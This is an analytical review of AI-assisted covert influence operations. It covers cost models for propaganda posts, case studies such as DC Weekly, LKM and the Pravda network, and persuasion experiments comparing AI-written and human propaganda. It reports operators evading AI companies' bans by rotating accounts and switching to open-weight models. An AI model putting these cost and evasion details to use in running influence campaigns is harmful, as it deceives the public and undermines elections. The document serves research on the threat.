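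Schroeder and colleagues count stronger proof of identity among the most promising options. Cryptographic credentials could show that a real person runs an account without revealing that person's identity. However, millions of people online lack identity documents, criminals can hijack verified accounts, and dissidents depend on anonymity. They would also cut the profits of companies that sell fake engagement, test how persuasive new models are, and set up an "AI Influence Observatory" to pool evidence. The preprint proposed a UN-backed body, while the *Science* article describes a looser network of universities, non-governmental organisations and multilateral institutions.

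Credentials and action against the sellers would also hinder conventional bot networks, because they raise the price of accounts and engagement. They would do little against an operation that already has real people to post its material.

### Attention as the limit

*Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) responds to warnings that AI would flood the internet with falsehoods. It argues that extra supply matters only if the existing supply is short or some demand is unmet, and it finds no evidence of either. Misinformation is already free and plentiful, yet the average internet user sees very little of it, and a small, very active group consumes most of it. Members of this group have the same access as everyone else, but they tend to distrust institutions or hold strong partisan views, so they seek it out. Similarly, conspiracy theories are available everywhere but are more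 popular in more corrupt countries.

Simon, Altay and Mercier also argue that improving the quality of misinformation would have little effect. Photoshop has long let people make convincing fakes, and propagandists often don't bother. Most of the public wouldn't see better fakes anyway, because they get their news from a handful of mainstream outlets. AI can improve reliable journalism as well. Because reliable content is so much more common, they say AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to tip the balance toward misinformation.

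A model can write a different message for every voter, but somebody still has to pay to put each message in front of the right person. In a footnote, the three set aside the possibility that matters most for agents, which is that chatbots might pose as humans, form relationships with people and then feed them misinformation. They called this "entirely speculative" at the time.

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, returned to the question after the 2024 elections. They argue that the fear of a flood of AI misinformation depends on three premises: AI must produce more misinformation than reliable information, the misinformation must reach people and hold their attention, and it must then persuade them. They grant the first for the sake of argument and call the second the main bottleneck. In one Indian study they cite, fewer than two dozen of 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages contained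 AI-generated content. That figure includes only AI content that researchers could recognise, and they could easily have missed ordinary text written by a model.

Simon and Altay argue that a lack of trust in the source also limits what AI can add. In their example, a poor smartphone video shared by the BBC will have far more impact than a polished one from a typical social media user, because people trust the BBC to have checked it. AI can improve the video but can hardly make its source more trustworthy. They doubt that repetition would make up for this. In a field experiment they cite, 1.7 million persuadable American voters saw an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal effect.

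A swarm would try to overcome the lack of trust by building up accounts that people come to trust. An account that spends a year giving useful advice in a parents' group may earn some of the trust that people give a neighbour, which differs from the authority of a broadcaster. Evidence about advertisements or anonymous posts is of little help in judging whether this would work.

In their 2025 paper, Simon and Altay accept that conversations with language models can significantly change people's opinions, but note that the experiments showing this paid people to take part. Models may also persuade mainly by supplying accurate facts, which would make them less effective at promoting false claims. Because couples rarely change their political views much to match each other, Simon and Altay see little reason to expect an AI companion to have more influence. The comparison is imperfect because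 people tend to choose partners who already agree with them, which leaves little to change, and because most spouses, unlike influence operations, aren't deliberately campaigning to change political views.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) reach a similar conclusion by looking at costs in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They examined every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections. Half of the cases, 39, involved no intent to deceive. For the other 39, they estimated what similar material would have cost without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor. Their estimates never exceeded a few hundred dollars. According to the News Literacy Project, "cheap fakes" such as slowed-down or selectively cut videos were seven times as common as AI-generated content during the American election.

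*Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?*, a summary of their 2023 essay, had already made the general point that AI "merely gives bad actors a cost reduction, not new capabilities", and that distribution was always the bottleneck. The 2024 article adds that misinformation mostly works on people who already agree with it, that these people are not demanding about quality, and that better technology will not persuade the rest.

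The price comparison works for single items. A campaign that wants one fake recording can easily afford a few hundred dollars, but it could not reasonably pay that much for each of the thousands of replies that a network of personas might post in a day. A database of known AI cases would also contain few covert text accounts, since their operators try to hide their use of AI.

The sceptics' evidence is also mostly about false content, which an influence operation may not need. Low demand for falsehoods does not show that people would ignore a friendly stranger with an ordinary opinion. This objection does not weaken the argument about scarce attention, because true posts compete for the same readers.

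All of these authors limit their claims. Simon and Altay restrict theirs to broadly democratic countries, and allow that AI content could matter more in "data voids", topics on which little information circulates. Kapoor and Narayanan think their analysis of demand fits best where a close race has already saturated voters with messages. In the Africa paper, Schroeder and colleagues describe a region where only 36% of people used the internet in 2025, which limits an operation's direct reach. But those users include many journalists, officials and teachers whose posts feed radio programmes and local conversation, so a message could still reach a much larger audience.

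Another objection is that the sceptics themselves focus too much on technology. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that influencers and political consultants often make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote someone, to limit legal and reputational risks. It argues that social context is a key constraint on whether content resonates, and contrasts this with explanations based on quality, cost and distribution, including those of Simon's and Kapoor's teams. On this account, knowing a community well may matter more than being able to pay for reach.

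### A smaller staff

Proponents of the labour argument accept that AI mainly reduces costs, but focus on who could not afford an operation before. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) make this argument most fully in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, although they expected AI to do more than save money. The report came from OpenAI, the Stanford Internet Observatory and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and drew on an October 2021 workshop with 30 experts.

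They include a simple calculation of when a model saves money. Suppose a worker earns w an hour and can either write H posts or review R machine-written drafts in that time. Each draft costs c in computing, and a share u of the drafts is good enough to use. The cost of one usable post is then:

- w / H if a person writes it
- (c + w / R) / u if a model writes it and a person reviews it

When computing costs are negligible, the model is cheaper if R / H is greater than 1 / u. For the model to be cheaper when only one draft in five is usable, a worker must be able to read more than five drafts in the time it takes to write one post. This requirement was modest even for the models of 2022.

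In an invented example, a worker paid $10 an hour writes ten posts an hour, so each post costs $1. If the worker instead reviews 100 drafts an hour written by a model, and a fifth are usable, each usable post costs 50 cents. If a better model makes nine in ten usable, the cost falls to 11 cents. Even a perfect model couldn't bring it below 10 cents, because someone still has to read every draft. An autonomous agent needs no reviewer, so only the cost of computing remains, but nobody catches its mistakes. Goldstein and colleagues note that mistakes may not matter to an operator who only wants to cause chaos around a topic, but they would matter to one who has spent months building a persona.

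Their examples show that such work needed few people, even with early models. A medical student posed as ordinary citizens and submitted AI-generated comments to a public consultation on Idaho's health programme for people on low incomes. Volunteers could not tell them from human-written comments. A researcher adapted a freely available model to the style of the message board 4chan and posted more than 30,000 of its messages there.

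Goldstein and colleagues conclude that cheaper writing would bring in new propagandists and give an advantage to companies that sell influence. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that writing gets cheaper but expect little to change, because they consider what a given operation can achieve. Goldstein and colleagues' argument is about how many operations there will be, and therefore the total harm.

Scarce attention would also limit the growth in total harm. If ten times as many operations compete for the same American voters, they mostly take readers from one another. New operations would add more harm where nobody previously thought the effort worthwhile, such as in local elections, minor disputes or smaller language communities. The labour argument is therefore strongest in these places, which are also likely to have the data voids that Simon and Altay treat as an exception to the sceptics' argument.

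In the Africa paper, Schroeder and colleagues expect people to keep supplying local knowledge, political judgement, credibility and access to accounts, while models handle volume, translation and variations on a message. Influencers, activists or ordinary supporters might post the AI-written text under their own names, a practice the researchers call "cyborg" propaganda. Such an operation would need fewer writers but would still have to recruit people whom others trust.

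### What the 2023 forecast got right

Goldstein and colleagues summarised their expectations in a table of seven potential changes, without dates or probabilities. By late 2026, those about producing content had held up best.

| Potential change | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| More propagandists, of more kinds | Partly borne out. One man in Bangladesh ran a fake news operation with his own program, but there is no count of operations that exist only because of AI. |
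| Hired firms become more important | Plausible. Companies in France and Turkey appear in recent cases, but the shift to hired firms had begun before these models. |
| Larger campaigns | Borne out for output. The French agency LKM Company published thousands of articles in about 20 languages. |
| Cheaper versions of existing tactics | Borne out for writing and translation. The case is less clear for testing content on one platform before using it on others, the example in the forecast. |
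| New tactics, such as one-to-one chatbots | Borne out in at least one case, in which an agent impersonated an Iranian activist in live conversations. |
| More credible and persuasive messages | Still in dispute. |
| Propaganda that is harder to discover | Mixed. Models can reword every post, but LKM's sites exposed themselves by publishing nearly identical articles within minutes. AI companies can also now see some operators at work. |

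The report also listed questions whose answers would determine how quickly propagandists took up the technology. One was when easy-to-use tools would reach the public, which OpenAI had already answered by releasing ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, weeks before publication. Another was whether propagandists would need specially built models. In the cases known so far, they have mostly used general-purpose ones, although AI companies' reports can reveal only the use of their own products. Goldstein and colleagues also asked whether governments would develop a norm against using language models for propaganda. Any such norm evidently did not restrain the Iranian state institutions that used Claude to plan operations.

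### Where the views part

Most of the disagreement comes down to six factual questions.

1. **Output and cost.** How much more can an operation produce with the same money and staff? Everyone expects some saving. For the labour argument to matter, it has to be large enough that people who could not previously run an operation now do. If accounts and distribution take up most of the budget, cheap text will not achieve that.

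2. **Persuasion by message.** Does a post written by a model change more minds than one written by a human propagandist? The sceptics expect little difference. Olejnik expects sheer volumes of plausible information to have a large effect. The labour argument needs only rough equality.

3. **Persuasion by conversation.** Simon and Altay accept that models can change minds in experiments. It matters whether the effect lasts, whether it holds for false claims, and whether people will talk to a stranger online for long enough when nobody pays them to.

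4. **Coordination.** Can many agents keep separate identities, share what they learn and change tactics without a person directing them? If they can't, a supposed swarm is closer to a troll farm with cheaper staff, and the labour argument describes it better.

5. **Spread.** Do operations that use AI attract more authentic engagement, meaning views, replies and shares by real people outside the operation? If attention is the limit, a tenfold increase in output should barely change how far they spread. If agents can join real communities, their posts should escape the circle of fake accounts more often than those of older networks.

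6. **What remains undetected.** Nearly all the evidence about real operations comes from those that somebody caught. If the operations on record achieved little, that could mean that agents don't work, or that the ones that do are still running.

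## Does AI let operations produce more for less?

DC Weekly is a rare case in which researchers can compare the same operation with and without AI, because its operators adopted a language model partway through the site's life. The site posed as an American news outlet with invented journalists, and it belonged to a Russian operation that spread false stories about Ukraine. *Generative Propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines the change. It is a different paper from the one of the same name about influencers and political consultants.

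### DC Weekly before and after AI

Most of DC Weekly's articles were filler, there to make the site look like a working newsroom so that the occasional fabricated story would seem credible. Until 20 September 2023, the site copied its filler word for word, largely from the hyperpartisan American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, and replaced the original outlet's name with its own. After that date the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched articles other outlets had published the same day. Some articles contained stray notes from a language model. One named OpenAI's GPT-3 as the source of the text, and others repeated the operators' instructions, such as to favour Republicans or sound cynical about NATO.

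Wack and colleagues downloaded a nearly complete record of the site before the BBC and Clemson University exposed it in December 2023, so the operators were not yet reacting to publicity. They compared 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. Output had dropped in the two months before the site switched to AI. Using those months as the baseline would have exaggerated the increase, so their main baseline was the busier period before the drop. Compared with that period, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day with AI. A regression discontinuity analysis, which looks for a jump at the date of the switch, also found a significant increase.

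The model may not have caused all of the increase. The researchers could not rule out other changes inside the operation, and the slowdown beforehand may mean that the operators were already reorganising. Saved writing time is an unlikely explanation, because the site had not been writing its own filler, and pasting an article takes less work than having a model rewrite it. More likely, the model helped to choose the articles. The leaked notes include scores for the importance of potential source stories, with reasons. A Fox News report on alleged abuses at the US tax agency, for example, scored 75. It isn't clear whether software acted on these scores automatically or a person looked at them first.

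The model also gave the operators more source articles to choose from. DC Weekly could take reports from Fox News, or translate them from Russian state media, and use the model to add the slant it wanted, whereas an outlet that only copies needs articles that already have that slant.

Wack and colleagues measured range by using software to sort text into 28 topics and then calculating the entropy of each article, which is higher when an article is spread over more topics. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, and it also rose for every other number of topics they tried. Because they averaged the entropy of individual articles, this shows that a typical article mixed more topics, but it does not by itself show that the site as a whole covered more. A newspaper whose articles each stuck to one subject would score low however many subjects it covered. A second analysis found that the site wrote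 much more about guns and crime in October than in June, even after accounting for coverage of Ukraine and Israel. The researchers could not tell whether the operators wanted that change or it was a side effect of using the model.

Finally, they tested whether quality fell as volume rose. They took ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and showed them to 880 Americans, who rated how far they agreed with an article's main claim and how credible they found the site. Articles from both periods raised agreement substantially. The copied ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the site seemed equally credible in both periods. With only ten articles from each period, the survey could have missed a modest loss of quality, but a 2023 model apparently rewrote propaganda without making it much worse.

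In the formula for an operation's effect, N (the number of messages) more than doubled, while p (the chance that a message changes someone's mind) stayed about the same. Most of the additional articles were there to make the site look real, so the operation did not necessarily change more than twice as many minds.

### What a usable post cost in 2023

Wack and colleagues had no information about what DC Weekly spent. The most detailed public cost estimate is in Musser's *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023). It covers short social media posts and uses the same formula as the labour argument, comparing the cost of writing a post by hand with the cost of having a person check a model's drafts.

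Musser took wages and workloads from job advertisements and press reports about the Internet Research Agency and Cyber Front Z, a later Russian troll farm. Pay ranged from $1.41 to $9.53 an hour, and employees wrote between 5 and 25 posts an hour. A post written by hand therefore cost between 6 cents and $1.91, or 44 cents on average. Musser estimated the computing cost of an AI draft at between 0.06 and 2.4 cents.

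The least certain input is how fast a propagandist can check AI drafts. Nobody had measured this, so Musser assumed that checking is between 2 and 10 times as fast as writing, based on studies of programmers who used AI suggestions. He then ran the formula with 10,000 random combinations of input values.

On average, the model became cheaper than an employee once 25% of its drafts were usable, though that threshold could plausibly be from 12% to 51%. If 75% were usable, each post cost about two thirds less. That would save around $3 million over a campaign of 10 million posts, with a plausible range of $430,000 to $9.4 million.

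Musser also asked whether AI companies could eliminate these savings by banning propagandists. He assumed that each ban would take up between half an hour and two hours of an employee's time, worth $6.84 on average. If the only alternative was writing by hand, frequent bans could make a model too expensive to use. But an operator who can switch to an open-weight model that is nearly as good will do so before the bans become that expensive. States would have little reason to train their own model. In one of Musser's scenarios, training a model for $4.6 million was more economical than adapting an existing one for $600 only if the state planned to produce more than about 410 million posts.

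All of this concerns the cost of writing content, but Musser points out that maintaining a large network of accounts often costs more. Musser also notes that not every propaganda office wants to save money. A department rewarded for having many employees may prefer to keep them.

### The same arithmetic at late-2026 prices

AI companies charge by the token, a word or piece of a word, and Musser assumed about 40 tokens for a post. In 2023, GPT-4 cost $60 per million output tokens. In late 2026, OpenAI charged $50 for its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, and 50 cents for its cheapest GPT-6 model, Luna. Luna's predecessor cost $6 when OpenAI announced it in June 2026 and $1.20 by the end of July, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026). *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) reported the 50-cent price in September.

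The table uses Luna's price in Musser's formula and keeps Musser's figures for wages and average review speed. The 95% figure is an assumption about how much models have improved.

| How the operation produces posts | Cost per usable post | Cost of 10 million posts |
|---|---|---|
| An employee writes them | 44 cents | $4.4 million |
| 2023 model, 75% usable, a person checks every draft | 13.5 cents | $1.35 million |
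| GPT-6 Luna, 75% usable, a person checks every draft | 11.8 cents | $1.18 million |
| GPT-6 Luna, 95% usable, a person checks every draft | 9.3 cents | $930,000 |
| GPT-4 in 2023, nobody checks | 0.24 cents | $24,000 |
| GPT-6 Luna, nobody checks | 0.002 cents | $200 |

Musser counted only the text of the post. If every request to Luna also included 1,000 tokens of instructions, the last figure would rise to $1,200.

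The steep fall in computing prices changes very little for an operation that checks its drafts. Paying someone to read them already made up almost 90% of the cost in 2023, so cheaper computing could save little. At Luna's price, a model costs less than an employee if about 20% of its drafts are usable, down from about 25%, but models had probably passed that threshold long before.

Operations save the most by removing the human reviewer, and they could have saved nearly as much in 2023. Doing without one has since become less risky. DC Weekly evidently didn't check every article before publishing it, and investigators learned how the site worked and when it had started using AI from notes the model left in the text. An operator whose model makes such mistakes once in ten thousand posts can take that risk more easily than one whose model makes them once in a hundred.

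### Staff that three operations would have needed

Three of the operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report give some idea of what this means in practice, although the company gives no headcount for any of them. Its general remarks suggest large savings. It says that AI let people with few resources work at a scale well beyond what they could have reached alone, and that four people producing content for Russian state media did what would normally take an entire team of trained editorial staff. It does not say how large such a team would be, so any staff figure has to come from assumptions about how fast people write.

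LKM Company, the French advertising agency behind the 70 fake local news sites, used software to request articles from Claude in a fixed format. The requests specified exact lengths and three or four links to other pages on the same site, which help the site rank higher in search results. Claude wrote some articles from scratch and rewrote real news reports for others, sometimes slanting them in opposite political directions for different audiences.

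At ten articles a day, one writer would need about four years to rewrite LKM's 8,913 articles, or eight years at five a day. Anthropic doesn't state how long the sites were publishing. If they published for six months, LKM would have needed 8 to 16 full-time writers, or 4 to 8 if they published for a year. Covering 20 languages would probably have required more people, most of them part-time or paid by the article. The estimate leaves out the more than 250 accounts that commented on the stories, because Anthropic doesn't report how much they posted.

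Generating the same articles with Claude Sonnet 5 would cost about $180 at mid-2026 prices, probably less than LKM spent on domain names. This assumes 2,500 tokens of input and 1,500 of output per article, at the prices Woolf gives of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens.

An agency that once needed a multilingual newsroom to sell this service can now offer it with a few staff. C. Shawn Eib of Alethea, a company that detects disinformation, argues in Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) that generative AI has lowered the cost of entry enough for many more firms to do so. The LKM case is consistent with that view, but one agency is not enough to establish how many others have followed. Most of the LKM articles that Anthropic identified drew little visible engagement.

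The man in Bangladesh automated his operation, but this saved him less labour than one might expect. He rotated through 29 Claude accounts to get around usage limits and avoid detection, and his program produced at least 1,500 headlines, 300 fabricated stories and 1,500 image prompts in support of the Awami League, the party that lost power in 2024. The program wrote 15 headlines and three stories at a time, so this took about 100 batches. A person who could make up ten short stories or 100 headlines a day would have finished the text in 45 working days. Finding 1,500 pictures and turning everything into video would have taken considerably longer without AI, but Claude only wrote the prompts for this part, and other software produced the images and video.

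His 29 accounts also illustrate Musser's point about bans. Even if Anthropic had banned 28 of them, replacing those at $6.84 each would have cost about $190.

The third operation is closest to what Musser had in mind. One person in Kenya had Claude write batches of exactly 50 posts meant to look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people. Many praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. At the speeds Musser found in Russia, an employee would need two to ten hours to write each batch. But the operator chose the topics, arguments and hashtags himself and sometimes brought 50 drafts for Claude to polish, so the model replaced only part of that work. He used the same template to advertise shops, with a link in every fifth post. The political posts were therefore a sideline to ordinary marketing work, and it is hard to say whether he would ever have hired anyone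 to write them.

### Copying was already cheap

Comparing AI with employees assumes that the operation would otherwise have had people write its content, which many operations never did. Musser lists Saudi Arabia and Egypt among the countries whose covert accounts had posted millions of tweets, but notes that a large part of those tweets were Quran verses that software posted automatically. A language model could not have made those posts cheaper.

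The Pravda network takes this approach further than anyone else. It publishes no original content. Its software copies and translates posts from Russian state media, Telegram channels and official websites, according to DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026). CEDMO, a research network in central Europe, studied 4.3 million of the network's articles and traced as much as 75% of the material to Telegram. By 28 October 2026, the network had published 15,046,455 articles on 88 websites in 47 languages, according to CheckFirst's *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (2026). It added around 18,000 articles a day during the previous month.

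At that rate, the Pravda network takes about 12 hours to publish as many articles as LKM's whole operation, a little over a day to match eight months of DC Weekly, and less than half an hour to match the 300 stories from Bangladesh. Many of its articles are only short posts from Telegram, so they are not equivalent to full news reports. But a script that copies and translates is enough for an operator who only wants as much text as possible in as many languages as possible, and the main obstacle to volume was gone before language models arrived.

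Publishing at this volume has some effect even though few people visit the websites. One of the network's English sites averaged 955 visitors a month, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries*. ISD, which researches extremism and disinformation, nevertheless found about 900 outside websites that had linked to the network's articles within a year (*Link by link*, 2025). Of the 303 in English, 81% treated the article as a credible source. ISD suggests that writers come across the articles because there are so many. LKM also wrote for search engines, so it was paying for a model to pursue a result that the Pravda network partly achieves by copying.

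Copying has limits. An investigator can search for a copied sentence and find the original, as Wack and colleagues could with DC Weekly's early articles. Musser notes that repeated text, stilted language and badly translated idioms have often given operations away. A copied article also keeps the slant of whoever wrote it. The Pravda network can accept that because Russian state media supply more pro-Kremlin material than it needs. LKM had no such supplier. It worked for whoever paid, and it needed the same event told in several ways for readers in the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo.

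Leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company under Western sanctions, give a sense of how long the rewriting takes when people do it. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes one of the agency's projects, which was aimed at Germany. According to a planning document from January 2026, the agency had created 200,000 web pages. Its goal was to edit 100 articles a month. At that rate, editing every page would take more than 160 years. The figures come from the agency's own documents and may be exaggerated, but they suggest that pages were easy to produce in bulk and slow to change to suit a purpose.

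A language model adds little volume compared with a script that copies existing content, but it lets an operation give each item its own wording and slant at about the same cost. The gain is largest for operations that have no friendly media to copy from or whose clients want different things, and smallest for a state that already produces propaganda around the clock.

### How much of the gain comes from agents

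A language model connected to an ordinary script could have produced all of these increases in output without an autonomous agent. DC Weekly ran a fixed sequence in which a model scored articles and rewrote them. LKM's software sent standard requests and published the answers. The Bangladeshi program ran with little supervision but made the same kind of batch every time, and the man in Kenya typed his requests himself.

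The exiled Iranian opposition movement in Anthropic's report did use an agent, but Anthropic does not report how much content it produced, so its output cannot be compared with that of the others.

Musser's formula gives a similar result for posts. At Luna's price, text generation with a human reviewer already removes 73% to 79% of the cost of writing, and removing the reviewer eliminates the rest. Operators can do that without an agent too, as the Bangladeshi operation shows, if the model is reliable enough or they are careless enough about errors.

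Agents could still save labor on tasks other than writing, such as finding conversations to join, deciding when to reply and keeping accounts active. The workloads that Musser collected give a hint of how much time these tasks take. Cyber Front Z employees who wrote comments had to produce 20 to 25 an hour, whereas Internet Research Agency employees who managed Twitter accounts had to post only five or six times an hour. If managing the accounts explains most of that gap, it took up more of the working day than writing did. The two jobs may also have differed in other ways, such as how long or careful the posts had to be.

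An agent needs far more computing than a program that only writes posts, because it reads its memory and the latest posts every time it decides what to do. If it reads 5,000 tokens and writes 300 for each decision, and posts once every ten decisions, then at OpenAI's prices for the GPT-6 models each post would cost 65 cents with Astra, 13 cents with the mid-priced Sol and less than one cent with Luna. OpenAI charges only a tenth as much for input that the model has recently processed, which would lower all three figures. Even so, an agent running on Astra, the best model, could cost about as much per post as the Russian employees in Musser's analysis, who averaged 44 cents. Agents would make an operation much cheaper only if a cheap model can run an account convincingly and the operator can get enough accounts. When the Israeli company IntelEye bought accounts, only about a tenth of them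 worked.

On this evidence, nearly all of the measured gain in output comes from text generation combined with ordinary scripts. So far, agents offer only a possible saving on account management, and nobody has published figures from a real operation that show how large it is.

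## Are AI-written messages more persuasive than human propaganda?

Cheaper text would matter more if each message also changed more minds. Researchers test persuasiveness by giving people a single text to read and then asking their opinion. These experiments measure something close to p, the chance that a message changes the mind of someone it reaches, but they provide little evidence about how many people a message reaches.

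### How a message experiment works

Researchers recruit a few thousand people through a survey company and randomly assign them to groups. One group reads a message written by a person, another reads one written by a language model, and a control group reads nothing or an unrelated text. Everyone then rates how much they agree with a statement. Because the assignment is random, the groups should have started with similar opinions, so any later difference beyond random variation comes from the messages.

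In an invented example, 30% of a control group that reads no message want to ban cars from the city centre, compared with 40% of those who read a human-written message and 41% of those who read an AI-written one. The AI message raises support by 11 percentage points over no message, but the quality effect, which is its advantage over the human message, is one point.

A simple experiment would need about 300 people in each group to detect the 11-point effect reliably, but about 38,000 in each group to detect the one-point difference. Asking people for their opinion both before and after they read reduces these numbers, but a study that finds "no significant difference" often can't rule out a gap of a point or two.

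A point also measures different things in different studies. Some studies report the share of people who agree with a claim. Others ask people to rate their agreement from 0 to 100 and report the average change, so a three-point effect may mean that many people moved slightly and hardly anyone switched sides.

### Real propaganda against GPT-3

The most direct comparison with real covert propaganda used GPT-3, an OpenAI model that is older than ChatGPT and now long out of date. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) started with six articles from covert campaigns that journalists or researchers had traced to Iran or Russia. One claimed that most American drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians, and another that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the Mexican border. For each topic, the researchers gave GPT-3 a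 sentence or two with the article's main point and three propaganda articles on other subjects as examples of style. GPT-3 then wrote three articles per topic.

In December 2021, 8,221 American adults took part. Each first rated the main claims of four of the articles without reading about them, and these ratings served as the control. They then read an article on each of the other two topics.

| What people had read on the topic | Share who agreed with the claim |
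|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3, all 18 articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3, without two articles that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3, with instructions and examples improved by a fluent English speaker | 46.4% |
| GPT-3, with improved instructions and the best of three articles per topic | 52.7% |

Without human help, GPT-3's articles were slightly less persuasive than the propagandists'. After a person either discarded the two failed articles or improved the instructions, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

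The last row overstates how persuasive the AI articles were. The researchers used the survey results to pick the best article on each topic, but a propagandist would not have those results when deciding what to publish. The highest of three scores is also partly luck, and the original articles were not selected this way.

These effects are all large, probably because the claims were obscure. Few people have a settled view on whether Saudi Arabia offered to pay for a wall, so an article that states as fact that it did gives them a reason to agree.

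### Policy arguments by ordinary writers

Opinions on familiar policies change less. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 Americans in late 2022, using GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Two of them compared AI messages with messages written by ordinary people recruited online, and the researchers offered $100 for the most persuasive human message. On a scale from 0 to 100, AI messages raised support for a public smoking ban by 3.6 points, and human messages raised it by 3.4. Support for an assault weapons ban rose by 1.8 points with AI messages and 2.4 with human messages.

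Neither difference between AI and human writers was significant, but the smoking experiment could not rule out an AI advantage of about two points, more than half of the whole effect. Readers thought the AI writers were better informed, more logical and less angry, and the human writers were more original and better at telling stories.

Bai and colleagues also had volunteers each read five AI messages and choose the one they expected to be most persuasive. The chosen messages did 0.9 points better than AI messages picked at random, a difference that just missed statistical significance. An operator who chooses messages by judgement should therefore expect a smaller gain than the best-of-three result for GPT-3 suggests.

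### Whether larger models write better propaganda

Newer models are far better at mathematics and programming, but their political messages are not much more persuasive. The largest test, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), used 24 models to write 720 messages on ten American policy issues. In the spring of 2024, each of 25,982 adults read one message or none. The models ranged from 70 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to an estimated 300 billion or more.

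In one study, no AI model's messages were significantly more persuasive than those the researchers had written. A model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points, and each tenfold increase in size added about 2.9 points. A curve that flattens sooner fitted the data somewhat better. According to that curve, a model ten times as large as the biggest in the study would move opinion by less than one point more than that model did, and a model a hundred times as large by 1.25 points more.

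Larger models seem to have done better mainly because they carried out the task more reliably. The researchers scored each model on whether its messages were coherent, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Models with low scores persuaded nobody. After the researchers adjusted for this score, size made much less difference. The best models already had perfect scores. This part of the analysis was exploratory, so this explanation is tentative.

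The performance of small models matters more to a propagandist. Qwen1.5-7B, an open-weight model that can run on a good home computer, was about as persuasive as Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, two of the leading models of the time. An operator who only needs short political arguments therefore loses little persuasiveness by avoiding the companies that watch for misuse.

The flattening curve applies to models that had not been trained to persuade. An earlier version of the paper, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), noted that models trained for that purpose might do better. Developers have also changed how they train models since 2024, and a curve based on size alone cannot predict the effects of those changes.

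### Tailoring a message to its reader

A language model can also write a different message for every reader, which no troll farm could afford to do. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, tested whether this makes messages more persuasive. Participants gave details such as their age, gender and politics, and GPT-4 used up to nine of these details to write a message on the spot. Other participants got a generic message or one tailored to details that were not theirs.

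Averaged over four issues, the tailored messages moved opinion by 4.8 points and the generic ones by 6.2, a difference that could be due to chance. Messages tailored to the wrong personal details moved it by 3.1 points. On sanctions against China, tailoring clearly made the message less persuasive, moving opinion by 7.3 points compared with 11.9 for the generic message. Using more personal details did not help. Tailoring may have failed because GPT-4 relied on stereotypes of groups such as older Republican women, or because the best argument for a policy is much the same for everyone.

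*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear advantage for tailored messages. However, *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) found that political advertisements matched to a reader's personality worked better than others. Personality may be a better basis for tailoring than age or party. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed with critics that their own result does not rule out effective tailoring by AI.

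### Experiments with newer models

*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found almost no difference between AI and human persuaders. Across seven studies with 17,422 participants, the average AI advantage was 0.02 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero. This average may hide real differences between models and formats, because the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and some studies tested conversations rather than single messages.

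Results since then are somewhat more favourable to AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that AI can match human experts at writing persuasive static text. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), people read charity appeals written as social media posts. The appeals by GPT-4.5, personalised or not, outperformed those by human writers, some of whom had a background in behavioural science.

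The most recent large test of political text took place in June 2026. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) compared paragraphs in which British adults explained their political views with versions produced by Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o. These models all date from 2025 or earlier. The writers could edit the AI versions but usually left them alone. When 7,996 other people read the paragraphs, the AI versions moved their opinions 1.4 points further on a 100-point scale than the originals did.

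The AI version was 2.9 points more persuasive than the original when the AI had greatly changed the impression the writer made, but no more persuasive when it had changed that impression only a little. Writers who had seemed unsure gained the most in apparent confidence. The writers had been asked to explain an opinion, with no reward for changing anyone's mind, so they were easier to outperform than troll farm employees, who are paid to argue.

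*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that current models are more persuasive than human experts in live written conversations. For single messages, the evidence supports only a small advantage for models over ordinary writers and rough equality with skilled ones.

### How much depends on the writer AI replaces

Because AI-written messages are about as persuasive as human propaganda, a well-run troll farm would gain little or no persuasiveness per message by switching to AI. This fits the DC Weekly survey by Wack and colleagues, in which articles were about as persuasive after the switch to AI as before.

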